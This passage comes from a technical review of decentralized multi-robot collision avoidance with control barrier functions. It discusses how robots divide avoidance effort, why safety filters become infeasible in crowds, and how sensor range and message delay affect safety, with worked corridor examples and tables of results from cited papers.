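| Barrier that treats all robots as double integrators | 42.4% / 2.5 | 36.6% / 11.5 | 29.9% / 25.2 |
| Barrier that assumes worst-case neighbours | 33.4% / 0.0 | 3.9% / 1.4 | 1.0% / 1.4 |

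The unfiltered robots used a potential field, a simple controller that attracts a robot to its goal and repels it from other robots. All the other methods in the table used it for their nominal commands.

The worst-case row gives the results for a method in which each robot assumes no cooperation and treats its neighbours as obstacles that may move in the most dangerous way their speed limits allow. A third of the robots arrived in teams of ten, but almost none did in teams of twenty or thirty, because they froze before reaching their goals. A second version with a different task controller did no better, with arrival rates of 24.6%, 4.4% and 0.9% for the three team sizes.

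Kim and colleagues' filtered robots still violated the safety distance an average of 5.1 times per trial with 30 robots. Under the theorem there should be no violations, so its premises must have failed, most likely because some filters had no solution. Most of these violations were shallow, with an average depth of 1.8 centimetres, compared with 28 centimetres for the unfiltered robots with the strong pull. They were not necessarily collisions, because the safety distance includes a margin around each robot's body. The count varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 9.6, so a few bad runs probably account for much of the average.

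These results don't isolate the effect of the shares, because the methods in the table also differ in their robot models. A separate comparison varies only the shares and counts the steps at which a robot's filter was infeasible. With 30 robots, the infeasibility rate was 3.48% with equal shares, 2.29% with shares set by score without clipping, and 1.92% with the full rule. Most of the reduction came from the forward-only robots, whose rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62%, while the rates of the three most manoeuvrable kinds hardly changed.

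The division of work therefore matters, especially for the clumsiest robots. But a 1.92% failure rate is still high. Thirty robots running twenty steps per second take 600 filter steps every second, of which about eleven or twelve would fail. On those steps the robot brakes as hard as it can, with no guarantee that this is enough. Better shares cannot remove the remaining failures when several neighbours impose incompatible constraints on one robot. Kim and colleagues also do not report arrivals or violations for equal shares, so it is unclear how much the improvement in feasibility makes the team safer.

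Five small physical robots also ran the method, each configured to behave like one of the five kinds. The more manoeuvrable robots made larger detours.

### One robot does all of it

The shares are also complementary when one robot takes a share of 1 and the other takes 0, much as one of two people who meet in a doorway usually waits for the other. This split halves the number of conditions that the team has to enforce.

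Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, let robots bid for the duty. Write zij = 1 if robot i must enforce the condition for the pair and zij = 0 if not. The *coverage condition* is

zij + zji ≥ 1

so at least one of the two robots always enforces the whole condition. A robot's bid is the squared change it would have to make to its nominal acceleration to do so alone, and the lower bid takes the duty. Suppose that at 2.5 metres robot i plans to coast while robot j's task already makes it brake at 0.5. Treating the other robot as coasting, robot i would have to add 0.85 and bids 0.72. Robot j would have to add only 0.35 and bids 0.12, so it takes the duty. A robot that cannot meet the condition within its limits bids infinity, and if both do, both enforce the condition until one of them can manage it alone. Each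 robot also has a maximum number of duties.

A robot that does all the avoiding has to brake harder than one that does half. In the running example, the certificate requires 1.54 metres per second squared at 2 metres, which neither robot can produce alone. A designer who wants one robot to do all the braking must base the barrier on that robot's limit alone. This doubles the stopping distance from 1 metre to 2, so the robot has to start braking earlier. Autenrieb and Spiller use a different barrier and simulate many encounters between two robots to find gains that leave the filter with a solution.

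Coverage alone does not make the pair safe, because the responsible robot still has to assume something about the other's command. Autenrieb and Spiller's filter assumes that a neighbour with a communication link will mirror the manoeuvre, accelerating away equally hard, and that a neighbour without one will coast. Assuming mirroring makes sense when both robots enforce the condition, but it is risky after an auction. If robot i holds the duty and counts on robot j to supply half of the 0.85, but robot j has no duty and coasts, the pair gets only 0.42. Coasting is a safer assumption, but it can also be wrong, since a robot with no duty towards one neighbour may have to swerve towards that neighbour to avoid another.

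The safety theorem in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) requires that the command a robot assumes for its neighbour be no more favourable than the one the neighbour issues. A robot that assumes its neighbour will coast is therefore safe only if the neighbour does not accelerate towards it. The theorem also assumes that every local filter has a solution under any assignment that meets the coverage condition, which may not hold in dense traffic.

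In this version, a central layer assigns all duties by solving an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no decisions, and broadcasts the result. The program minimizes the sum of the same bids, subject only to the coverage condition. Because it doesn't cap how many duties a robot can have, each pair's decision is independent of the others, and the lower bidder in each pair takes the duty. Two robots could settle this themselves by exchanging their bids. A central solver would be useful only if the program included limits that made the pairs' decisions depend on each other, such as the auction's cap.

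In a simulation with 100 robots, all of them reached their goals in 7.50 seconds with the assignment, compared with 22.60 seconds when both robots of every pair reacted and their double reactions made the paths oscillate. But this simulation ignored acceleration limits, so a robot could always carry out its full duty, no matter how large. The auction paper shows safe runs with 3, 8 and 20 robots but does not compare them numerically with any other rule.

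### Shares from temperament and from observed behaviour

Some teams contain robots, or people, that differ less in ability than in willingness to give way. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, borrow a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which expresses as an angle how much someone weighs another's reward against their own. Each robot has a score θ, higher for a more altruistic robot, and for each pair they compute

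φi = (θi/(θi + θj)) × 90° and σi = cos² φi

The two angles of a pair add up to 90 degrees, so the robots' shares of the avoidance work are cos² φi and sin² φi, which always sum to one. The split depends only on the ratio of the robots' scores, so two robots with equal scores each take half, whether both are altruistic or both are selfish. Without some such comparison, two very altruistic robots would have no way to settle which one goes first.

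Lyu and colleagues' robots choose their velocities directly. The certificate limits how fast a pair may approach each other, and each robot's share is the fraction of that speed it may use. With scores of 2 and 1, the more altruistic robot may use a quarter of it and the other robot three quarters. A robot with a share of zero may not approach at all, but it never has to back away, so standing still always satisfies its conditions inside the safe set. Robots commanded by acceleration have no comparably simple action that always satisfies their conditions.

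The scores are the designer's choice, and both robots must know them. Remy and colleagues instead estimate willingness to give way from recordings of how people or robots behaved. They define responsibility as an agent's willingness to deviate from what it wanted to do, and model a pair as if it jointly minimized

λi‖ui − ûi‖² + λj‖uj − ûj‖²

subject to the joint barrier condition, with weights that add up to one. (Their full model has small extra terms and lets agents violate the condition at a cost.) A low weight makes deviation cheap, so the agent with the low weight does most of the work. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and only the pairwise condition matters, the first agent makes 80% of the correction.

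A program fits the weights by solving this problem for every recorded moment, comparing the predicted commands with the recorded ones, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. A neural network can make the weights depend on the situation, including the cars' positions and the road layout.

Remy and colleagues acknowledge that this method describes behaviour and does not guarantee safety. Its results also depend on a guess about what each agent wanted. For example, if a driver brakes to take an exit but the model assumes she wanted to keep her speed, it will count her braking as consideration for others.

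### Yielding and negotiation

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, put the preference for which robot yields into the objective and leave the safety condition undivided. Their robots move through a warehouse where straight corridors cross, and a central controller picks all accelerations. A *yielding matrix*, with an entry qij for each ordered pair of robots, shifts the optimum. If q12 is larger than q21, robot 2 accelerates less and lets robot 1 pass. Unlike a plain filter, the matrix affects the accelerations before any safety condition binds.

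The preference is soft, so circumstances can override it. In one simulation, robot 1 had priority but braked to a stop 10 metres before the crossing, and robot 2 went first. A fixed crossing order would have left robot 2 waiting. Rostomyan and colleagues also prove that the robots cannot all stop before the crossing and stay there, provided that a stationary robot's task always requires it to move and at least one robot has priority over all the others. The simulations involve only two robots, and under a central controller the robots lose the independence that shares were meant to provide.

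Distributed optimization keeps the computing local and still aims for the answer a central computer would give. Xiao Tan and Dimos Dimarogonas are among the control theorists who have developed such schemes for barrier conditions. A simple version for one pair shows the principle. The robots enforce

bi ≥ r/2 + y and bj ≥ r/2 − y

which add up to the joint condition for any number y. They then tell each other how costly a little more braking would be and shift y towards the robot for which it is cheaper, until neither can save anything. In the earlier case, where robot j was already braking at 1 metre per second squared for its own reasons, y = −0.42 leaves robot i with nothing to do.

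Half shares need no messages and an auction needs one bid from each robot, but a negotiation may need many rounds of messages while the robots keep moving. If each round took 10 milliseconds and the pair in the example needed twenty, the robots would move 40 centimetres closer together before agreeing. They can act safely before the negotiation finishes as long as both use the same y. If a lost message leaves them with different values, their parts of the work may again add up to less than the whole.

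### Effort is not blame

Most of these papers call a robot's share of the work its "responsibility", but a larger share does not mean the robot is at fault. The Khepera takes 80% of the work because it can, and an auction gives a robot the whole duty because it can detour most easily. Blame in road traffic, by contrast, depends on who broke a rule, and a driver with right of way does not lose it by having better brakes.

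Giving each robot its own share of the joint condition makes it easier to find which robot failed. A violation of the joint condition alone does not show this, but with separate conditions, an investigator who has a record of the states and commands can check each robot individually. In the example where both robots took 30%, however, both would pass the check at the moment they left the safe set. The fault there lies with whoever designed a rule that let the two robots compute shares that did not add up to 100%.

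## When no permitted command satisfies every neighbour

The theorems for robot teams assume that every robot's filter finds a permitted command at every step. Each neighbour adds a condition on the two components of the robot's acceleration. In a crowd, there may be no acceleration that satisfies all these conditions, however fairly the team has divided the work of avoiding collisions.

### Half-planes and a box

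A robot's possible accelerations can be drawn as points on a plane. Wang and colleagues limit acceleration separately along each axis, so the permitted accelerations fill a square around zero. In the running example, the square extends from −1 to 1 metre per second squared along each axis. Each neighbour's condition permits only the half-plane on one side of a straight line. The filter needs a point in both the square and every permitted half-plane.

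Sometimes the half-plane of commands allowed by a single neighbour's constraint does not overlap the square of commands within the robot's limits. This happened to the slow Magellan robot when responsibility for avoiding a collision was split equally between robots. Splitting it in proportion to each robot's braking power prevents the problem.

Conditions from different neighbours can also contradict each other. If a robot must accelerate to the left at 0.3 or more because of one neighbour, and to the right at 0.3 or more because of another, the two half-planes have no point in common, so stronger motors would not help.

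Finally, the half-planes may overlap only outside the square. Suppose one neighbour approaches from the left and another from the right, each about 16 degrees behind the line straight across the robot, and the condition for each requires the robot to accelerate away from it at 0.56 or more. The robot can satisfy either condition alone by swerving sideways, but to satisfy both it must accelerate forwards at 2 or more, twice its limit.

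Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, use the term *internal compatibility* for conditions that have a common solution when the limits on commands are ignored. Conditions that conflict with each other need a different remedy from conditions that conflict only with the limits, but a standard solver reports both cases simply as infeasible.

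### Three robots in a corridor

The earlier example of three slow robots in a row showed that every pair in a team can be safe even when the team cannot avoid a violation. The next example uses the running values to show what the filters do in such a case. A robot stands still in a corridor too narrow for passing, and a neighbour approaches from each side at 1 metre per second. Every robot can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, and the safety distance is 0.5 metres.

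When each neighbour is 0.8 metres from the middle robot, both pairs are inside their safe sets. If both robots in a pair accelerate apart, they need 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop closing, and they have 0.3 metres before they reach the safety distance. But the outer two robots are 1.6 metres apart and closing at 2 metres per second. Even if both brake fully, they come 1 metre closer, which leaves 0.6 metres between them. The middle robot needs 0.5 metres on each side, or 1 metre in total, so at least one gap falls below the safety distance within about 0.37 seconds, whatever the three robots do.

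At 1.05 metres the situation is harmless. The outer robots can stop in 0.5 metres, leaving 0.55 on each side, even if the middle robot does nothing. Yet with gain 1 the certificate requires 1.24 metres per second squared of separating acceleration from each pair. Under equal shares, the middle robot must accelerate at 0.62 away from both its left and right neighbours, which no command can do. Its filter has no solution once neighbours approaching at this speed are closer than 1.5 metres.

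A central computer can leave the middle robot alone and make the outer ones brake, but it doesn't always succeed either:

| Gap on each side | Gain | Required from each pair | Middle robot's filter, equal shares | Central filter | Can all gaps stay above 0.5 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 m | 1 | 1.24 | no command | no command | yes |
| 1.05 m | 8 | 0.45 | no command | outer robots brake at 0.45 | yes |
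| 0.99 m | 8 | 0.92 | no command | outer robots brake at 0.92 | no |
| 0.80 m | 8 | 1.82 | no command | no command | no |

An infeasible filter therefore does not imply an unavoidable collision, or vice versa. At 1.05 metres with gain 1, the central filter has no solution, although full braking by the outer robots would keep everyone apart. At 0.99 metres with gain 8, it still has a solution, although even full braking would leave the robots a centimetre too close.

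The state at 0.8 metres lies inside every pairwise safe set, but every joint command takes the state out of at least one. The intersection of these sets therefore need not be forward invariant, even though each pairwise h is a control barrier function for its own pair.

The contradiction in the middle robot's filter comes from dividing the pairwise conditions among the robots. A central computer that could command accelerations of any size could satisfy every condition at once by pushing all the robots hard enough away from the centre of the group. For robots that can accelerate in any direction, the central problem can therefore be infeasible only because of acceleration limits, while the divided problem can also be infeasible because one robot's conditions contradict each other.

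### Loosening the conditions

Wang and colleagues offer a *relaxed* certificate. The ordinary condition lets h fall at a rate of up to γh³. The relaxed one raises this limit to kγh³, where the filter chooses a factor k of at least 1 for each neighbour, with a penalty for moving away from 1. The permitted rate is still zero at h = 0, so h still cannot become negative. In the proof, a larger k acts like a faster clock. It makes h shrink sooner, but h does not reach zero in finite time as long as k stays finite. In the 2017 two-robot simulation, the relaxed certificate cut the time of intervention from 4.5 seconds to 2.9.

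In the corridor at 1.05 metres with gain 1, the middle robot can stay where it is if its filter raises k to about 12 for both neighbours. At 0.8 metres, k would have to be about 2,100. From that distance no command can keep the robots apart, so k has to grow without bound as h approaches zero. The theorem requires a finite k, so it no longer guarantees safety. The filter still returns a command at each step as k grows, so a designer who uses this version should cap k and treat a steep rise as an alarm.

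*Slack* is a cruder method. The designer adds an allowance to the condition itself, with a penalty for using it. The filter then always has a solution, but the allowance does not shrink to zero at the boundary, so h can become negative and the safety proof no longer holds.

When some condition must be violated, how the robots spread the violation still matters. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compared letting each robot relax its own conditions independently with using a central program that keeps the worst-violated condition as close to satisfied as possible. Over 87 paired simulations, the central program lowered the share of infeasible steps from 6.1% to 4.3%. In the 24 runs where it was used, the share fell from 17.3% to 10.7%.

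### Keeping room to brake

A robot that takes velocity commands can always choose zero velocity, but a robot with momentum needs room to stop. Wang and colleagues reserve this room with a *braking* certificate. Where the ordinary certificate requires that a pair of robots can bring their relative speed to zero, the braking certificate requires that both can stop, each braking along its own line of travel, without getting too close to each other in the process.

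Draw a circle with the robot's stopping path, which is v²/2α long, as its diameter. If both robots of a pair brake, each stays inside its own circle, so the pair is safe whenever the two circles are at least the safety distance apart. The new barrier function is the squared distance between the circles' centres minus the square of the safety distance plus both radii. (The printed formula uses one robot's acceleration limit for both circles, but the proof needs each robot's own.)

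Full braking works for all neighbours at once, unlike swerving away from one of them. As the robots slow, each circle shrinks inside its former outline, so a team can always brake together safely if every pair meets the new condition. In the corridor, an outer robot's circle is half a metre across, which raises the smallest allowed gap to the resting robot from 0.75 metres to 1 metre. The safe set now excludes the hopeless state at 0.8 metres and includes the harmless one at 1.05 metres.

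The trade-off is that the robots have less free space. Two robots driving in convoy at 1 metre per second must keep 1 metre apart instead of half a metre, even though their gap would not change if both braked. In the two-robot simulation, the braking filter intervened for 5.4 seconds, the longest of the three versions.

A filter with these stricter conditions can still have no solution. Wang and colleagues therefore add a rule that a robot in this situation brakes as hard as it can until it stops, then waits until its filter has a solution again. According to their theorem, a robot that starts safe and follows this rule stays safe.

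The proof is incomplete. The preceding lemma shows that a pair is safe if *both* robots brake, but the proof of the theorem considers only the robot whose filter has no solution. Its neighbour's filter may still have one, in which case the neighbour continues under its filter, meeting only its own part of the pairwise condition and leaving the rest to the first robot. The first robot cannot meet its part for every neighbour by braking, because full braking is a permitted command and its filter would have had a solution if full braking satisfied all its conditions.

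In a two-robot example, one robot is parked and the other approaches at 1 metre per second from exactly 1 metre away, on the boundary of the safe set. The moving robot has to brake at its full 1 metre per second squared to stop in time. However, the 2017 formula assigns part of the required braking to the parked robot, which is already stationary. The parked robot's filter has no solution, so it stays where it is. The moving robot's condition requires it to brake at only a third of a metre per second squared. If its task is to keep driving, it brakes only that much and ends up inside the safety distance.

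Starting farther away does not prevent this. With gain 1, a step-by-step calculation shows the moving robot still travelling at about 0.35 metres per second when it reaches the half-metre mark. The other robots can always brake fast enough to avoid a stationary one, as Wang and colleagues remark, but the divided condition does not make them brake in time. The theorem therefore fails as stated for the decentralized filter. Designers can repair it by making a moving robot meet the whole demand that its own motion creates, or by making the neighbours brake too.

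### Charging each robot for its own motion

*Asymmetric Design of Control Barrier Function for Multiagent Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Etchu, Origane and Kurabayashi, 2023) makes each robot responsible for its own motion. In its simulation of the same corridor, two robots approach a resting one from both sides. When the robots share responsibility for avoidance equally, the middle robot has no permitted command that satisfies both neighbours between about 1.5 and 3 seconds into the simulation.

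Their shares depend on velocity. Each robot's condition contains only the part of the closing speed that its own movement causes, and the two conditions still add up to the joint one. A moving robot can satisfy all of its conditions by decelerating at the rate (γ + 1/T)v, where v is its speed and T is a time constant in their barrier function, and a parked robot can do so by staying parked. Because this command does not depend on where the neighbours are, it satisfies the conditions for all of them at once.

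They then simulated twenty robots that start on a circle and all head for its centre, with 100 runs for each of three gains. The table shows the number of runs in which at least one filter had no solution.

| Gain | Shares by own motion | Equal shares | Earlier speed-based shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that basing shares on speed is not enough. The earlier rule also used the robots' speeds, but it adjusted only one term of the condition and failed in every run.

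Etchu and colleagues also tested three real robots on guide rails, with a safety distance of 0.4 metres. The outer two started at 0.3 metres per second. The robots clearly came too close with equal shares but stopped at a safe distance with the new shares. Noise from the laser scanners still made the middle robot's limits cross occasionally.

The method removes contradictions but does not limit acceleration. With the settings of the corridor simulation, the command guaranteed to satisfy the conditions is a deceleration of 42 times the robot's speed, which is 42 metres per second squared for a robot moving at 1 metre per second. A gentler command may also satisfy them, but the proof does not show that one exists. For the robots of the running example, the guaranteed solution lies far outside the square.

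### Fallback manoeuvres for a whole group

The alternative repair is to make neighbours brake together. It builds on keeping a prepared manoeuvre, usually called a backup in this literature, available at all times. *Guaranteed Obstacle Avoidance for Multi-Robot Operations with Limited Actuation* (Chen, Singletary and Ames, 2020) applies this idea to teams with limited actuators. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to teams that mix five kinds of robot, from double integrators to car-like robots that cannot reverse.

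Every robot has a stopping manoeuvre that it can physically carry out. A car-like robot, for example, must keep its steering within what its current speed allows, and a forward-only robot may not roll backwards. For each pair, the filter simulates both manoeuvres until both robots stand still and records the smallest value of two margins, one based on the distance between the robots and the other on a combination of distance and closing speed. If neither margin becomes negative, the pair is *recoverable*. By the distance margin alone, the corridor robots are recoverable at 1.05 metres but not at 0.8.

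At each step an ordinary barrier filter with equal shares proposes a command for every robot. If that filter is infeasible, it proposes braking. Kim and colleagues then blend the proposal with the stopping manoeuvre:

applied command = stopping command + λ × (proposed command − stopping command)

λ runs from 1 (the full proposal) down to 0 (the full stopping manoeuvre). The algorithm picks the largest value on a fixed list for which every pair is recoverable after the step.

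All robots in a connected cluster of interactions use the same λ. This closes the gap in the 2017 argument, because no robot continues on its way while relying on a neighbour that has switched to braking. λ = 0 is also always available. If the cluster is recoverable now and every robot carries out one step of its manoeuvre, the cluster is still recoverable, because the robots can carry out the rest of the same manoeuvre. The team's safety therefore no longer depends on whether the ordinary filter has a solution.

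In dense traffic, the common λ holds back more robots, because a single tight pair restricts every robot in its cluster and clusters grow as robots crowd together. The robots in a cluster also have to agree on λ at every step, which takes considerably more coordination than using fixed shares. In a hardware run with five robots, one of each kind, the ordinary filter's commands broke the separation condition. With the additional filter, the robots satisfied the condition and reached their goals. Kim and colleagues also simulated teams of up to 30 robots.

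Robots that stop safely may then stay stopped in a *deadlock*, because each one's task pushes it against a condition set by another. Wang and colleagues break deadlocks by nudging every stuck robot to the same side, so that the group circles clockwise. This works only where the stuck robot's filter still allows it some movement.

### Measuring how much room is left

To classify deadlocks, Wang and colleagues already computed how far all of a robot's conditions could tighten together before no permitted command remained. Recent work uses this quantity to act before the room runs out. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, define the margin as

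margin = the largest value, over all permitted commands u, of the smallest surplus among the conditions

where a condition's surplus is the amount by which u exceeds its requirement. The filter has a solution exactly when the margin is zero or positive. For the middle robot in the corridor at 1.05 metres, equal shares give a margin of −0.62 with gain 1 and −0.22 with gain 8.

The margin can disappear in one control step. Yang and He simulated a single drone that had to stay within radio range of two fixed stations, with a control step of half a second. The drone had a comfortable margin of 12 metres per second squared, but the ordinary filter's next command would have reduced it to −0.19 in one step. The drone could then still have met either range condition alone, but not both together.

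Their controller predicts the margin that each of nine commands would leave one step later. The commands are evenly spaced from the ordinary filter's choice to the command with the largest current margin. The controller takes the command closest to the ordinary filter's choice that keeps the predicted margin above a chosen threshold. In the example, it moved three eighths of the way toward the largest-margin command and kept a margin of 1.46.

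In a larger simulation, four drones had to form a chain of radio links from two fixed stations to a vessel offshore. On a moderately long route, both controllers finished all 20 runs, and the new one never intervened. On a longer route, the ordinary controller finished none of its 20 runs because its filter became infeasible after about 32 seconds. The new controller first intervened 1 to 2 seconds before that point and finished all 20 runs.

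This is weak evidence about collisions, because the conflicts came from the limit on radio range and no two drones came within 385 metres of each other. In all 20 starting states, each drone was within 2 metres and 0.2 metres per second of the same nominal state along each axis, so the runs amount to one scenario with small variations. The ordinary controller had no fallback manoeuvre, and its run counted as a failure once its filter had no solution, although every link was still within range.

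Sah and Keshavan measure feasibility for the whole team and use the result to divide the work. Their test assigns weights to the pairwise conditions and compares the weighted demand with the most that all the robots' actuators could supply. A joint command that satisfies every condition exists if and only if the demand never exceeds the supply, whatever the weights.

In the corridor at 1.05 metres, equal weights on the two pairs are the critical choice. The middle robot's contributions cancel, because whatever helps one pair harms the other equally, so the outer robots provide the entire supply of 1 metre per second squared. With gain 1 the demand is 1.24, and the team falls short by 0.24. With gain 8 the demand is 0.45, which leaves 0.55 to spare. The calculation illustrates their general result that, with the usual barrier constructions, tuning the gains changes the demand but never the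 supply.

The same mathematics gives the best division of the avoidance work. A linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the shares that maximize the smallest margin of any robot. In the corridor with gain 8, it assigns all the work to the outer robots and none to the middle robot, and every filter then has a solution. With gain 1, no division works, because even the central filter has no permitted command.

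Sah and Keshavan tested the rule on groups of 6 to 12 robots that could accelerate only along their heading, crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. They ran each method on the same 160 random tasks with identical robots and another 160 with robots of mixed strength.

| Division of the work | Infeasible steps, identical robots | Infeasible steps, mixed robots | Mixed runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
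| Equal shares | 50.4% | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Shares by capability | 48.2% | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimized shares | 6.0% | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |
| Central filter | 6.8% | 5.6% | not reported |

The optimized shares fail about as often as the central filter. They cannot do better than it at any one state, so their slightly lower rate for identical robots must come from runs that passed through different states. Shares by capability hardly helped here, although they reduced infeasibility in their designers' tests. Those tests used up to 30 robots in more than four times the area, and most of the robots could manoeuvre more freely, so the failure rates from the two sets of tests are not comparable.

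When a filter fails, the weights also show which pair is causing the conflict. In 52 recorded conflicts, relaxing the pair the method identified restored a solution 94% of the time, while relaxing the closest pair, the obvious guess, did so at most 6% of the time.

But a central computer must solve the linear program from the state of the whole team and broadcast new shares at every step, 50 times per second in these simulations, leaving each robot only the final choice of its command. The test also covers only the current state, so a team can pass it and still be heading for a state like the one at 0.8 metres. Of the mixed runs, 15% still ended in a violation. Sah and Keshavan have not yet tried the method on hardware.

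Zhong and colleagues try to keep drones out of such states using only local information. They prove that the conditions are compatible if, seen from each drone, all the others lie in a single octant (one of the eight regions into which three perpendicular planes divide space). A drone with neighbours on opposite sides cannot meet this requirement. They therefore add it to the filter with slack, as a preference that steers each drone away from being surrounded, and allow no slack in the safety conditions.

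Their argument that contradictions become more likely as a team grows is weaker. It relies on the fact that n drones have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise conditions but only 3n command components. This count does not establish the claim, because in their model, as in the corridor, sufficiently large commands that push every drone away from the centre of the group satisfy all the joint conditions, unless a drone points straight up or down. The contradictions arise once each drone has to satisfy half of every condition by itself, as their decentralized filter requires.

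They ran 100 simulations for each of three traffic patterns and three team sizes. The table compares their method with plain half shares for 150 drones. Each entry gives the percentage of drones that arrived without a collision and, after the slash, the average number of infeasible steps.

| Traffic pattern | With the added preference | Half shares |
|---|---|---|
| All drones converge on one point | 95.9% / 194 | 91.6% / 242 |
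| Two circles, one flying inwards and one outwards | 100% / 69 | 94.1% / 140 |
| Two groups meet head-on | 95.6% / 164 | 89.1% / 215 |

The preference helps in all three patterns and adds a fraction of a millisecond of computation per step, but about six of the 150 converging drones still failed in an average run. Infeasible filters are probably not the only reason, because the barrier's calculated dh/dt omits the growth of the safety distance with speed. Zhong and colleagues treat the speed-dependent part of the distance as an additional margin. They also flew groups of four, six and eight small real drones to opposite positions without a collision, but these groups were far smaller than those in the simulations where the filters failed most often.

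## Short sensor range, late messages and uncertain positions

A filter can find a permitted command at every step and still let two robots collide if it uses the wrong positions and velocities. Sensors have a limited range, messages arrive late, computers run in discrete time steps, and measurements contain errors.

### Neighbours that appear late

If the robots in the running example had sensors that reached only 2 metres, their sensor range would be shorter than the neighbourhood radius at either gain. With gain 1, two robots approaching head-on at 1 metre per second each should start to slow when they are about 2.9 metres apart, but they would not detect each other until they were 2 metres apart. The certificate would then require a separating acceleration of 1.54 metres per second squared, which the pair could still produce.

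A single pair of robots is therefore safe with any sensor range above 1.5 metres, the distance the pair needs to stop. The full neighbourhood radius matters in a crowd. If a robot first detects several neighbours 2 metres away on different sides, their conditions all take effect at close to full strength, and the filter is more likely to be infeasible.

A designer can fit the neighbourhood radius within a 2-metre sensor range by lowering the top speed to 0.43 metres per second at gain 1, or to 0.83 at gain 8. Keeping the top speed at 1 metre per second requires a gain of about 44. If the range is below 1.5 metres, the robots have to slow down whatever the gain. At a range of 1.2 metres, the highest safe closing speed is √(4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.67 metres per second, or 0.84 for each robot.

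*Decentralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Collision Avoidance in Quadrotor Teams* (2024) similarly calculates the shortest detection range at which, for given gains, the barrier remains valid whatever the quadrotors' relative velocity at detection. Wind and other disturbances increase the range required. *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions* (2025) surrounds each robot's undisturbed path with a "tube" that contains every position a disturbance could push the robot to. The robots' communication range must be at least the safety distance plus the margins that the tubes require.

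An obstruction shortens a sensor's range in one direction. At a blind corner with 1.2 metres of clear view, a robot has to slow to 0.84 metres per second even if its sensor reaches 10 metres, because another robot may be coming the other way. *SEAMLiS* (2026), which deals with robots exploring unknown spaces, proves that a robot avoids hidden obstacles if its sensor reaches at least as far as the safety radius plus the braking distance, and if a second barrier keeps the sensor turned so that obstacles in the robot's path come into view in time. The proof also assumes that the filters for heading and position always have a solution. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a simpler rule for flying robots without a map, which requires the velocity to stay inside the sensor's field of view.

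A narrow field of view causes another problem in teams. If robot i comes up behind robot j, which has only a forward-facing camera, i detects j but j does not detect i. Robot j then does not carry out its share of the avoidance, so i has to satisfy the whole condition by itself whenever j may not have detected it.

### Messages that arrive late

Suppose robot i knows its own state exactly, but its latest message from robot j is 0.2 seconds old and gives j's approach speed as 1 metre per second. If j has kept its speed, it is now 20 centimetres closer than its reported position. If it has accelerated at its limit of 1 metre per second squared, it is 22 centimetres closer and approaching at 1.2 metres per second.

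In the worst case the closing speed is therefore 2.2 metres per second, and the pair needs 2.2²/4 = 1.21 metres to stop. Adding the safety distance and the 22 centimetres gives a minimum distance of 1.93 metres from j's reported position, compared with 1.5 metres when the data are current.

Robot i can do better by extrapolating, that is, by assuming that j has kept its reported velocity. The predicted position is then wrong by at most 2 centimetres, and the least distance is 1.21 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 1.73 metres. Of the 23 centimetres that the delay still costs, 21 come from not knowing j's present speed. (The calculation relies only on j's acceleration limit. If i also knew that j could not exceed 1 metre per second, the least predicted distance would stay at 1.5 metres.)

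When the robots meet head-on, the two rules make them brake at the same place, because j's reported position lags 20 centimetres behind its true one. Extrapolation helps in other encounters. If i follows j in convoy at 1 metre per second, j's reported position is 20 centimetres closer to i than the true one, and the fixed allowance adds another 22 centimetres. Robot i then has to stay 0.93 metres behind j, compared with 0.53 metres if it extrapolates.

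Because of the delay, each robot computes the required separating acceleration from its own data, and the two results differ. The robots' complementary shares still add up to enough acceleration as long as neither result is too low, so the allowance has to cover the worst case.

Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn this reasoning into a filter. Each robot surrounds a neighbour's predicted position with a sphere of radius

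½ × (acceleration limit) × (age of the data)²

The neighbour must be somewhere inside the sphere, so a robot that stays at least the safety distance outside it cannot be too close. With the running example's limit, the radius is 2 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, 50 centimetres after one second and 2 metres after two. If no message arrives, the spheres eventually grow so large that the filter has no permitted command.

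Book and Bradley's robots transmit when a neighbour needs the information, whereas in most communication schemes a robot transmits at fixed intervals or when its own state has changed enough. A robot knows what it last sent and when, so it can work out how large its own sphere has become in a neighbour's filter. It sends an update when a score combining this uncertainty with the risk of collision passes a threshold, or when a maximum interval has passed. In simulated pursuits, this reduced the number of messages by 77.5% compared with the usual schemes, without a collision. *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026) follows a similar principle, with robots reconnecting only when they must to keep their estimation errors within a set that is known to be safe.

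Book and Bradley's theorem assumes that the filter always has a solution and that, whenever a message arrives, the gap is not closing too fast for its size. The second assumption can fail when a message shows that the neighbour has sped up. The simulations also assume an ideal network. If a message were lost, the sender would underestimate the size of its sphere in the neighbour's filter.

Delay tends to grow with the number of robots, even when each robot's computing time barely increases. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated drones that take turns on one radio channel. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a round takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and half a second for 100, so a drone in the larger group may act on positions half a second old.

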